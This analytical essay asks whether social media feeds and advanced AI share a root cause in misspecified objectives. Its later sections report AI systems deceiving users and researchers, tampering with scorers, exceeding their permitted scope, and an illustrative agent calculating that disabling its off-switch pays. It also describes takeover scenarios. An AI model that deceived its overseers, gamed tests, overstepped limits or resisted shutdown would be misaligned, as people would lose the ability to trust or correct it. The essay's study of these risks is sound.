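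The essay is mainly about chatbots, but its argument is even stronger when applied to feeds. If a company wants engagement and engineers perfect its feed's intent alignment, the feed will produce more engagement than today's feeds do and may harm users more. Progress on the technical problem would therefore worsen the conflict between the company and its users.

These writers can all accept that AI has technical faults. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Separating AI's Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems*, accept, for example, that AI systems mix up facts. But they think weaknesses in political and economic systems are the main influence on how people develop and use the technology.

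### Four gaps

Someone who calls a feed misaligned may be thinking of any of four gaps:

| Gap | Example | Who would want to close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Design gap, between what the designers meant and what they coded | YouTube rewarded clicks and got misleading thumbnails | The company |
| User gap, between the company's interests and the user's | A notification at midnight brings a tired teenager back to the app | The user |
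| Society gap, between the company's interests and society's | Users enjoy insulting their opponents, and everyone else lives with the hostility | The public, including people who never use the platform |
| Impulse gap, between a user's impulses and considered wishes | Someone spends an evening replying to posts they hate, then regrets it | The same user, on reflection |

Only the design gap is misspecification in the narrow sense, where somebody fails to write down what they wanted. Russell uses the term more broadly, for an objective that omits something people care about, and all four gaps fit that definition. The broad meaning is legitimate, but it is less useful for identifying what went wrong. For example, it also covers a tobacco company that maximises cigarette sales, whose objective omits its customers' health but not because of a programming error.

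One way to identify a design gap is to ask what the company would do if it fully understood its feed. If it would change the formula for its own reasons, the formula was a mistake; otherwise, the company's interests conflict with someone else's. By this test, YouTube's ranking by views was a mistake, because the company switched to watch time even though views fell.

The answer can differ between companies. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the new rankings increased the time people spent on X but reduced it on Facebook. If X wants people's time, its existing formula was failing the company as well as its users, which suggests a gap between the formula and the company's goal. Facebook stood to lose users' time from the change, so the critics' objection fits Facebook better than X, at least on the evidence of this one experiment on desktop computers.

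The impulse gap is different because the conflict is within one person. It would exist even if a charity ran the feed, although a company that profits from impulsive behaviour has less reason to address it. Measuring behaviour over a longer period may not help much. According to *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), platforms that claim to optimise for long-term value mostly measure it by retention or sustained engagement. A person who opens an app every day for five years may love it or be unable to stop, and the retention figure is the same in both cases.

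### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's 2018 ranking change is a good test case because leaked documents show what the company planned, what it built, what its staff then learned, and how management responded.

The change had a commercial motive from the start. CNN's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes internal charts of falling engagement, which led Facebook to plan a new metric in December 2017. Publicly, Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their wellbeing, according to The Wall Street Journal (2021), as quoted by Slashdot. The new ranking was supposed to encourage contact between people who knew each other and to cut down on passive viewing of material made by professionals, a habit that some studies had linked to poorer mental health.

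Staff had little more than a month to turn this aim into numbers, and an internal note quoted by CNN shows them wondering how to use "rigorous research and science" to weigh a like against a comment in that time. The metric they produced awarded points for likes, comments and replies to event invitations. Emoji reactions, including the angry face, were worth five likes each because, according to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook took a reaction as a sign that the post had made a stronger emotional impression.

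Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, wrote to a Facebook official in 2018 that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. One BuzzFeed post had spread as people argued about race, but its videos and its articles on self-care and animals did poorly. The Wall Street Journal points out that BuzzFeed had an interest in opposing any change that reduced its audience.

Facebook's own researchers had no such interest, and they reached similar conclusions. They found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage and sensationalism because these drew comments and reactions. They wrote that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares" (quoted in Political Wire, 2021). In 2019 they reported that parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India had complained that the change forced them to be more negative on Facebook, according to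 Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*. Newser, summarising the Journal's account, also reports that Zuckerberg resisted some proposed fixes because he worried that they would reduce engagement.

Facebook disputed this picture. A spokeswoman told CNN that the new metric was no "sea change", since the company had already used likes, comments and shares. She added that it had drawn on extensive research and tested several versions. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* reports that the company also said partisan divisions had a longer history. Facebook was right about the history, but that does not answer the complaint that its formula rewarded outrage.

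If Zuckerberg meant what he said about wellbeing, the problem began as a design flaw, when employees in a hurry chose weights that worked against that aim. It became a conflict between the company's interests and those of its users and the public once researchers had reported the side effects and management had rejected fixes in order to protect engagement. A more cynical reading is that Facebook wanted engagement all along and offered wellbeing as the public justification. The documents contain evidence of both motives but do not show which mattered more to the decision-makers.

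The warnings are also limited as evidence of harm, because they concern what people posted and shared and do not measure how much the change polarised anyone. A manager may reject a fix because it seems unlikely to work, though the reported reason here was engagement.

The episode exposes a weakness in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of regularly updating the objective. The remedy assumes that the person making the updates wants true value to rise and uses the proxy only for convenience. Facebook's researchers saw at least some of the damage, but the person with authority to correct the formula also valued the proxy for its own sake, so better measurement would not have been enough.

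### What the youth-harm cases established

Thousands of lawsuits accuse social media companies of designing their platforms to hook children. They bear on the critics' objection because they raise the question of what the companies knew. By November 2026 only two had produced jury verdicts on youth harm among the cases below:

| Case | Result | Finding on knowledge or intent |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico against Meta, March 2026 | $375 million penalty | Meta knew it was damaging children's mental health, and hid what it had learned about the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms |
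| A young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles, March 2026 | $6 million in damages | Both companies knew their design or operation was dangerous to minors, or likely to be |
| States against Meta, August 2026 | Settlement of up to $17.1 billion | None |
| Two teenagers against Meta and Snap, Los Angeles, autumn 2026 | Settled during jury selection or shortly before | None |

The Los Angeles verdict is the most direct finding about design. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the plaintiff, known as KGM, started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Her lawyers pointed to endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. The jury decided that the companies had failed to warn of the danger and had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. Any one of those three was enough, so the finding does not imply that anyone wanted to hurt her.

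Ten of the twelve jurors sided with her and two consistently disagreed. Her lawyers had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm. Meta blamed her turbulent home life, and YouTube said she had averaged about a minute a day on its short videos. Jurors also had to ignore the content of what she watched, because US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post. The verdict is therefore a poor test of the ranking formula, which mainly selects content. The judge later refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

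The New Mexico jury considered whether Meta's algorithms prioritised sensational or harmful content, but it also considered executives' statements about safety, the failure to keep out children under 13, and evidence from investigators who posed as children online (Associated Press, 2026). The verdict therefore does not show how much the algorithms contributed. Meta said it would also appeal this verdict. In October 2026 a judge in the same state ordered Meta to pay a much larger sum, $25 billion, and called its deception intentional. That case concerned users' control over their personal data (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*), so it does not resolve questions about feeds and teenagers.

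The August settlement was the largest but produced the fewest findings. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that Meta admitted no wrongdoing. In June the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had ruled that alleged deception and harmful design were disputed facts for a trial to resolve. Jurors heard Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testify that the company consistently put profit before safety. Ortutay's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) quotes his testimony that Meta earns nothing from people who "step away from the product". Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun to defend the company's record, but the trial ended in its second week, before Zuckerberg was due to testify and without a jury verdict.

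Later test cases have added little. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled with both teenagers in the second Los Angeles case. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap did the same days later.

Two juries have thus rejected the idea that the companies did not know about the danger. If those verdicts survive appeal, they support the critics, since a company that understands a danger and carries on has made a choice. But a company can know about a harm without aiming to cause it. If it wants engagement and accepts the resulting harm to teenagers, it has an objective that leaves out their welfare. This is very close to what Russell describes, except that the objective belongs to the company rather than the software.

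The terms of the settlement show how competition strengthens that objective. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which only a parent can lift. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar terms, the limit falls to one hour. MLex (2026) puts Meta's guaranteed payment at $12.1 billion over ten years, with another $5 billion if the other companies join. Even the full $17.1 billion averages $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* interprets the sliding payment as a way to soften the competitive harm to Meta if the others refuse. A company that restricts teenagers on its own may lose them to a rival, whatever its executives would prefer.

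### Companies as optimisers

Russell has acknowledged that these simple algorithms are "protected by very large corporations". A company that profits from a ranking formula can hire lawyers and reject a researcher's proposal, so if feeds offer any early example of a machine that people struggle to switch off, the example has to include the company.

A bolder reply is that the company is itself an optimiser with an incomplete objective. Rosenstein, criticising the industry, argues that corporations have been "reward hacking" since the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century. In AI, reward hacking means scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats its purpose. One of his examples is American healthcare, where treatment is profitable and prevention is not, and the country spends 30 times as much on managing disease as on keeping people healthy.

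Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model fits this view if society replaces the human and the company replaces the robot. Profit is the proxy, and teenagers' sleep is one of the attributes it omits. Laws, taxes and court judgments are the updates. Couldry's complaint about capitalism is then a version of Russell's complaint about machines, and the two men would disagree mainly about whether to correct companies or machines first.

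The analogy fails in some important ways. In the model, the human writes the proxy to get something for themselves. Users and the public never gave Meta its objective, so it is odd to say they specified it badly. Shareholders, who have a better claim to have set it, may be satisfied with it. A company is also made up of people with consciences and careers, some of whom leak documents or testify, as Béjar did. Companies also do not pursue a single number as consistently as the theorem assumes.

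Accepting the analogy also creates a problem for Russell. If any company that chases profit at others' expense is a misaligned optimiser, feeds are just one example among many, and tobacco companies were another, without using machine learning. The shared-root claim would then cover more cases, but feeds would be weaker evidence about the dangers particular to AI.

### Harm without anyone intending it

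In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) defines functional misalignment as a mismatch between the observable behaviour an algorithm optimises and what people want, need or value. This explanation doesn't require a coding error or a greedy owner. Lerman calls the misalignment "functional, not intended" because the system works as designed.

The explanation has three steps. First, the behaviour that platforms record is mostly quick and emotional. It comes from what psychologists call System 1 thinking, as opposed to slower, deliberate System 2 thinking. Quick reactions are more frequent and more consistent than considered judgments, so algorithms learn to predict them best. Second, what the algorithm shows people affects what they do next, and their behaviour becomes its training data, so small early differences can grow large. Third, across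 millions of users the result may be hostility or distorted ideas of what is normal, although no one chose either.

One of Lerman's examples helps test Couldry's diagnosis. In the MusicLab experiment, published in 2006, people listened to songs by unknown artists, ranked by previous downloads. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, and the winners varied widely between identical copies of the site. Quality, which the researchers measured with a separate group, was a poor guide to popularity. The ranking was not personalised, and the researchers were not selling advertisements. A crude proxy and a feedback loop were enough to produce a bad ranking. Bad song charts are much less serious than political hatred or teenage depression, but the experiment shows that removing the profit motive would not remove every fault.

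Lerman proposes a framework but reports no new measurements. Lerman attributes both polarisation and poor adolescent mental health to functional misalignment, while acknowledging that researchers still debate whether social media causes the mental health problems. Experiments on real feeds have found only small effects on polarisation, which is another reason to be cautious about blaming one cause for so many problems.

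Lerman's recommendations are closer to the critics' position than the word "misalignment" might suggest. Collecting more data about impulsive behaviour would only measure the wrong thing in more detail, and more accurate predictions could make things worse. Openness is not enough either, because users who know that a feed is built to hold their attention are still susceptible to it. Lerman wants limits on optimisation itself, and changes to the incentives that make misalignment "the path of least resistance" for companies competing for attention.

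Parts of Meta's settlement already work this way. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default block on use between midnight and 6 a.m., a ban on showing teenagers how many likes a post has, and the option of a feed that is not personalised. The overnight block applies regardless of the weights Meta's engineers put on comments or shares. But the settlement lets Meta set those weights, so a teenager who keeps the personalised feed will still see posts chosen by Meta's formula for the rest of the day.

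## Does the argument carry over from feeds to extinction?

X's engineers cut ragebait by changing a weight, and Meta's settlement with the states blocks teenagers' use overnight by default. The software did nothing to prevent either change. Russell's warning is about machines that might, and he uses feeds to make it more credible. His December 2023 statement to the Senate covers the whole inference in a few sentences. Spelled out, it has five steps:

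1. Feeds are simple optimisers with the wrong objective, and they have done serious harm.
2. The wrong objective caused the harm, so other optimisers with wrong objectives will tend to do harm too.
3. A more capable optimiser has more ways to pursue its objective, including blocking human interference, acquiring resources and deceiving people.
4. People will build such machines and get their objectives wrong.
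5. They may be unable to correct a machine before the damage is permanent, so a wrong objective could cost humanity control and perhaps its existence.

### What feeds can support

Feeds offer the most support for the prediction that people will get objectives wrong. Companies gave billions of people a system whose objective left out things those people cared about, partly because nobody could measure those things. Facebook's management resisted some fixes even after the company's researchers had reported the side effects. That is a reason to doubt that developers of powerful AI will notice a bad objective and promptly replace it.

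The evidence of serious harm is weaker. X's algorithm promotes angry posts, but the experiments that switched whole algorithms on or off detected no effect on partisan hostility.

Feeds provide no evidence that machines will resist correction. A ranking system can only put posts in order. It can't copy itself or send an email, and none is known to have deceived its engineers or resisted being switched off. Russell told the Senate that feeds are "very simple algorithms, of course". His argument that smarter machines would go further rests on reasoning about what helps a machine achieve an objective, whatever the objective is.

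A hypothetical example shows how that reasoning works. A machine completes one unit of work a day, and its objective is to maximize its total over 100 days. There is a 30% chance that its operators will switch it off after day 10. If it ignores this, it can expect to complete 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73 units. If it spends two days disabling the switch, it completes 98. Disabling the switch increases the expected total whenever the chance of a shutdown is above about 2%. Survival isn't part of the objective, and the calculation would be the same whether the work was folding shirts or curing diseases. But the plan works only if the machine knows about the switch, can disable it and avoids being caught.

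The agent's objective also has to include future work. If only today's work counted, the agent would lose a unit by disabling the switch and gain nothing. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Science, 2024), Michael Cohen, Russell and colleagues therefore single out long-term planning agents as the dangerous kind. They argue that a sufficiently capable one would have reason to protect its reward from human interference, and that safety tests might not reveal this because the agent could behave well whenever it recognised a test.

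By that standard, feeds are a poor example of the dangerous kind of machine. Most of the ranking formulas that platforms have described cover only the user's next response, and YouTube's long-horizon system covered the next 4 to 10 hours.

The worry is also much older than feeds. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, trace it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 about the difficulty of making sure that "the purpose put into the machine" matches what people want. Alan Turing had concluded in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The strength of the reasoning about shutdown doesn't depend on how harmful feeds turn out to be.

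### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbots are a better test than feeds because they write their own text and can address it to one person. Some companies also train them partly on users' approval, a proxy much like engagement.

In April 2025 an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight, much as a feed adds up weighted predictions. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

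The updated GPT‑4o did well in OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and released it. Three days after completing the release, it began restoring the previous version. The company later said that releasing the update was the wrong decision. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

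Platforms have made this mistake with feeds. OpenAI optimised a signal that was easy to collect, and users responded well in a short test, but neither the signal nor the test revealed what was going wrong.

An essay on jasmi.news quotes a tweet by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling feeds "the first at-scale misaligned AIs". The essay attributes the obsequiousness of an OpenAI model to conflicts between safety and product goals, and between what users want on reflection and what they reward with a thumbs-up. It argues that the fault was not in the model, since OpenAI was able to make it less obsequious and did so. That seems right about the cause, but it's hard to know whether the company would have acted so fast without the public ridicule. Either way, people corrected the system within days, and it did nothing to stop them.

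Experiments have pushed training on approval much further. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, began with a small language model from Meta that had already been through safety training. The model talked to simulated users, played by other language models, whose reactions the researchers converted into thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. They retrained it on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process several times. They covered four kinds of conversation:

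| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talk resembling therapy | Support for a harmful desire, such as drug use | Encourage the desire |
| Booking a ticket, when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | Say that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky step, such as trying smoking | A good experience after taking the step | Leave out the dangers, so that more users took it |
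| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, even though nobody had rewarded deception itself. The researchers found the same pattern in larger models from a different family.

They then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to identify them from clues in their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It learned to do this because treating the two groups differently earns the highest average rating. Suppose these users rate encouragement 1 and sensible advice 0, and everyone else does the reverse. Encouraging everyone then earns an average of 0.02, advising everyone sensibly earns 0.98, and giving each group the response it prefers earns 1.

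Targeting also made the problem hard to detect. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Adding safety examples improved the model's scores on the safety tests but did little to reduce the behaviour, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder to spot.

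Williams and colleagues also examined the reasoning the model wrote before it answered. That reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes while describing how to manipulate them. The researchers don't treat this as proof of intent, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produces an answer.

No real people took part, and the researchers concede that the advice setting was unrealistic, but they cite a study from the same period in which Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators. Conversations in the researchers' own experiments lasted only one or two turns. When they optimised over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. So these models learned to deceive by optimising for almost immediate approval, just as a feed that optimises only for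 immediate clicks can polarise people.

The study provides some of the evidence that feeds do not provide for Russell's argument, because its system had a wrong objective and learned to deceive. But the system deceived users about bookings and drugs, and did not try to stop its developers from retraining it. It also found its tactics by trial and error over many rounds, without having to plan them in advance.

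A more recent result from OpenAI is encouraging. According to gentic.news's summary, researchers mixed a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and concern for human well-being into a model's usual training. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests, which covered behaviours such as deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone also improved its results in other areas. This suggests that good behaviour can spread from one area to another, as bad behaviour did in the 2024 experiments. Those experiments also give reason for caution, because the safety data improved test scores without removing the harm to vulnerable users.

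### Goals that nobody wrote down

Russell identified the hardest problem for his own comparison in his Senate statement, where he wrote of language models, "We don't even know what their objectives are." Developers know what signals they used to train a language model, but not what goals, if any, the model has acquired.

The gap arises because engineers train a system by adjusting its internal settings towards whatever behaviour scores well, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. Suppose engineers reward a delivery robot each time it reaches a loading bay, and every bay in the training buildings happens to have a red sign. The robot may learn to look for loading bays or for red signs, and it would get a perfect score either way. But in a building where a red sign marks a fire exit, a robot that learned to look for red signs delivers parcels there. The engineers'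 objective was correct, so making it more complete would not have helped. They needed more varied training buildings, or some way to see which goal the robot had learned.

An agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game, *CoastRunners*, is a real example of the opposite fault. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the designers assumed that a high score would mean racing well. The agent found a place where it could circle endlessly, crashing into a wall and another boat, and score more than it could have by finishing. This is the King Midas problem, in which a system pursues the objective it was given but that objective is wrong, and social media feeds are another example of it.

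The two faults can also combine. The Deep Feed's *OpenAI traces goblin quirk in GPT-5 models to personality training feedback loop* (2026) describes a harmless case. OpenAI had built a reward to reinforce a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to score answers higher when they used creatures as metaphors. The models began to mention goblins and gremlins too often. The reward was slightly wrong, and the habit also got into other training data and spread across versions from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. Someone reading only the reward's specification would have had no reason to expect this spread.

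Learned goals are a serious problem for the shared-root claim. The theorem about incomplete objectives assumes that the robot optimises the proxy it is given, and a system with learned goals may not. We could save the claim by broadening it to any machine that pursues something people don't want. But that is close to the definition of misalignment, so we would learn almost nothing from the claim.

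Russell's preferred design, a machine that aims to satisfy people's preferences but must learn what they are, only partly avoids the problem. CHAI calls the mathematical version an assistance game. Critch and Russell point out that such a machine has a reason not to deceive the person, because deception would spoil its evidence about what the person wants. They also concede that it could malfunction if the designers misspecify parts of the game, and that the simplest version ignores that the machine might change people's preferences. Developers would still have to make sure that training produced a machine that had this aim and didn't just behave as if it did.

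Technical changes have brought Russell's two concerns closer together. In 2023 he told the Senate that language models are trained to imitate people. By July 2026 he was emphasising large reasoning models, which developers also train with "verified rewards", such as credit for an answer that a computer can check. In the magazine article *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Gardels summarises Russell's view of these models and writes that they relentlessly pursue an objective. Someone chose that objective, so it can be wrong in the same way as a feed's. The model may also have picked up other goals from imitation, or learned to pursue something that only coincided with the reward during training.

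### What frontier agents did in 2026

The most advanced AI systems now work as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Their behaviour is far more relevant to Russell's later steps than anything a feed has done. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The research groups METR and Redwood found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how an automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

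This looks more like the King Midas problem than like a mysterious learned goal. People used a test as a stand-in for real ability, and the agents pursued the test instead. The boat-racing agent also pursued a stand-in for what people wanted, but it could only steer a boat, whereas these agents attacked another company's systems. Russell's claim that more capable optimisers will find more ways to pursue a flawed target now has some evidence behind it as well as theory.

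Cheating has already made capability harder to measure. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can handle, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. eWeek (2026) reports that the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR does not consider its test reliable at the upper figure. The evaluators could tell that this model was cheating, but that would be much harder with a model that hid it well.

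OpenAI decided in September to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on The Wall Street Journal's reporting, says the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and tried to act beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against its unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is valuable because it keeps an agent working when something blocks its way, but a persistent agent that doesn't distinguish between a broken link and a rule someone put there on purpose will try to get round both.

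The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions. In some cases they had accessed government websites without permission.

These events support the claim that capable systems will deceive people and overstep limits. They do not show that people have lost the ability to correct such systems, since OpenAI found the problems in testing, withheld the model and stopped training. Russell is more pessimistic about what comes next, and Gardels quotes him on a "loss-of-control transition", after which AI systems would achieve their objectives whether or not people agreed with them. Russell thinks it also matters when the time left before that transition becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. Most people he talks to believe the world has already passed this earlier threshold. That judgement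 depends on two unknown lengths of time, and feeds can't help us estimate either.

### Does capability make alignment harder?

One can argue from present misalignment to future danger without mentioning feeds. Developers trained early versions of ChatGPT to be honest and inoffensive, yet it confidently stated falsehoods and users could talk it into giving dangerous instructions. The boat-racing agent surprised its designers. Both systems were capable of doing what their developers wanted, so lack of ability doesn't explain the failures. These faults were hard to predict and sometimes hard to fix, and they appeared under quite different training methods. A more capable system would find more loopholes in its reward, and its work would be harder for people to check. If it also understood that it was being trained, it could behave well until it no longer had to.

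There are two main reasons for optimism. A more capable system may better understand what its trainers meant by their feedback, and so make fewer mistakes in new situations. A misaligned system is also usually less useful, which gives its developer a reason to fix it before release.

The events of September 2026 provide mixed evidence. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Yet within weeks the company was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. A more capable model is evidently not always less aligned than the last, but the consequences are likely to be worse when its alignment fails.

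A feed can be misaligned with its users and still be very useful to its owner, so the owner has little reason to change it. An agent that deceives its own developers is also misaligned with the company, which has strong reason to stop it. In this respect, the comparison with feeds is too pessimistic. That incentive is not enough, however, if the agent deceives its developers so well that they think it is useful, or if they see the problem but fear that a rival will release its own model first.

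### Catastrophe without a single rogue machine

Russell himself has co-written an account of the danger that looks quite different from the one he gave the Senate. Critch and Russell note that *Human Compatible* had modelled humanity as one person and its machines as one machine, and say that this view "is not enough". They published their taxonomy in June 2023, a month before his first Senate testimony. It sorts harms by who was responsible, what they expected and whether they meant any harm, and illustrates most of the categories with fictional stories:

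| Type of risk | Who is responsible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuse responsibility | Nobody in particular | Automated companies gradually stop serving people |
| Bigger than expected | Creators who foresaw no major impact | A popular advice chatbot leads groups of friends to quit their jobs together |
| Worse than expected | Creators who meant to do good | An email assistant makes its users anxious and distrustful |
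| Wilful indifference | Creators who accept harm as a side effect | A company's automated testing finds that it gains users by making them cause problems for each other |
| Criminal weaponisation | Criminals who intend harm | Terrorism |
| State weaponisation | Governments that intend harm | War or oppressive policing |

The email assistant most resembles a feed. It learns from whether people send the replies it suggests, and they send them more often when it has made them nervous about offending someone. Its creators later wish they had also asked users how they felt about their email. Critch and Russell conclude that people can use a technology often without benefiting from it.

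On their scheme, if we accept Facebook's stated aim, its 2018 ranking change would move from "worse than expected" to "wilful indifference" even though the ranking objective stayed the same. The category would change because of what people knew and did about it, which the phrase "misspecified objective" leaves out.

Their main route to extinction, the Production Web, involves no rogue machine. Companies adopt software that helps managers make decisions, and later let it do the managers' jobs. Automated companies work faster and more cheaply, so those that insist on keeping human workers fall behind. Prices fall and life improves almost everywhere. Eventually a group of automated firms in mining, construction, power, transport and manufacturing can supply one another without human involvement. Their objectives are a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which the software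 learned by imitating human executives. The firms no longer need to please people, and they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. By the time people agree that they must stop the firms, they already depend on those firms for basic needs. The story ends with an economically ruinous shutdown, a war with the companies, or human extinction.

Incomplete objectives play a part in the Production Web story, but competition contributes as much. A company that corrected its software's objective would lose business to those that hadn't. Russell cited the taxonomy to the Senate as a source of scenarios in which people lose control to a machine pursuing a given objective, but that describes only part of the Production Web.

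The scenario is fictional and comes with analogies rather than a probability. One analogy is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse that damage. Another is the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to shut down or even regulate. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that Critch and Russell's categories do not explicitly consider the killing of everyone, although extinction is one of the Production Web's possible endings.

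By 2026 Russell was giving competition a larger role in his explanations. He told an interviewer that the heads of AI companies are trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, because investors would replace any one of them who stopped alone. Asked why people would risk their own extinction, he mentioned a species of sloth that seems to have become addicted to a sedative in its food and lost interest in breeding. He blamed a mismatch between long-term interests and short-term rewards, as in human drug addiction (Gardels quotes the exchange). The comparison would fit a teenager who scrolls past midnight, but in it the faulty reward is in the animal or person harmed, whereas the shared-root claim places it in the machine.

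### Feeds as a cause of catastrophe

Feeds might also contribute to a catastrophe directly. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the simulation in which a news recommender polarised its users, distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and loss of trust build up and reinforce one another until society can no longer withstand a shock it would once have survived.

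In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) similarly propose that some documented effects of AI already act as "risk factors", by shifting power between states, companies and citizens and by damaging the quality of information. The term comes from the philosopher Toby Ord and means something that may not destroy humanity itself but makes a catastrophe more likely or weakens people's ability to respond. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not kill everyone but could lead countries to use or develop weapons that would.

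Some of the examples involve the companies that own feeds more than the feeds themselves. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site until the two sides agreed. A company able to do that can also make itself hard to regulate. Another example is the belief that the United States and China are in an AI race. Even if exaggerated, this belief could discourage both countries from taking precautions.

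On this account, feeds could raise existential risk even if they don't resemble a superintelligent machine and the two dangers have no common cause. A small effect could also matter. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an existential catastrophe this century from war, disease and other causes is 5%, and that feeds raise it to 5.25% by making cooperation harder. That extra quarter of a percentage point would be an enormous harm because everyone's life is at stake.

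But the risk-factor account depends on feeds really doing that damage, so the disappointing results of experiments on polarisation threaten it more than they threaten Russell's. If feeds turned out to have no effect on politics, Wiener's worry about machines would still stand, but the risk-factor account would lose one of its main pathways, although the power of the companies would remain. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present their idea as a hypothesis and do not estimate the size of the effect. One way to test it would be to examine whether communities that relied more on feeds for news were slower to cooperate during the same past epidemic, after allowing for pre-existing differences in age, income and trust in government.

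## Does one diagnosis blur harms that need different remedies?

Russell himself does not trace every harm from AI to a misspecified objective. In his July 2023 Senate testimony, he listed bias, manipulation, disinformation and lost jobs as separate risks of existing systems. He blamed bias on prejudiced or unrepresentative data, and on people who misunderstand the setting in which a system will operate. He proposed settling on precise definitions of fairness, perhaps different ones for different sectors. For disinformation he wanted watermarks, labels and independent ratings of information sources, and for lost jobs he suggested preparing people to work in personal services. He mentioned the quantity that engineers train a system to maximise only under manipulation, where he discussed feeds.

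The claim of a shared root cause covers only feeds and loss of control, so this list does not contradict it. But the claim helps legislators only if the shared diagnosis leads to some shared remedies.

### Testing the diagnosis harm by harm

| Harm | Whose objective did the system serve? | Would a better objective have prevented it? | Who has to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsive use by minors | The platform's | Partly, since autoplay and notifications also keep children in the app | Platforms, regulators, courts |
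| Hostile political content | The platform's, and that of people who post for attention | Partly: it could stop the feed adding to the hostility, but not stop people posting | Platforms |
| Biased decisions | An employer's, lender's or court's | Sometimes, but not if the data are poor or the use is wrong | Organisations that use the system, lawmakers |
| Surveillance | A government's or company's | No, since better performance means more surveillance | Legislatures, courts |
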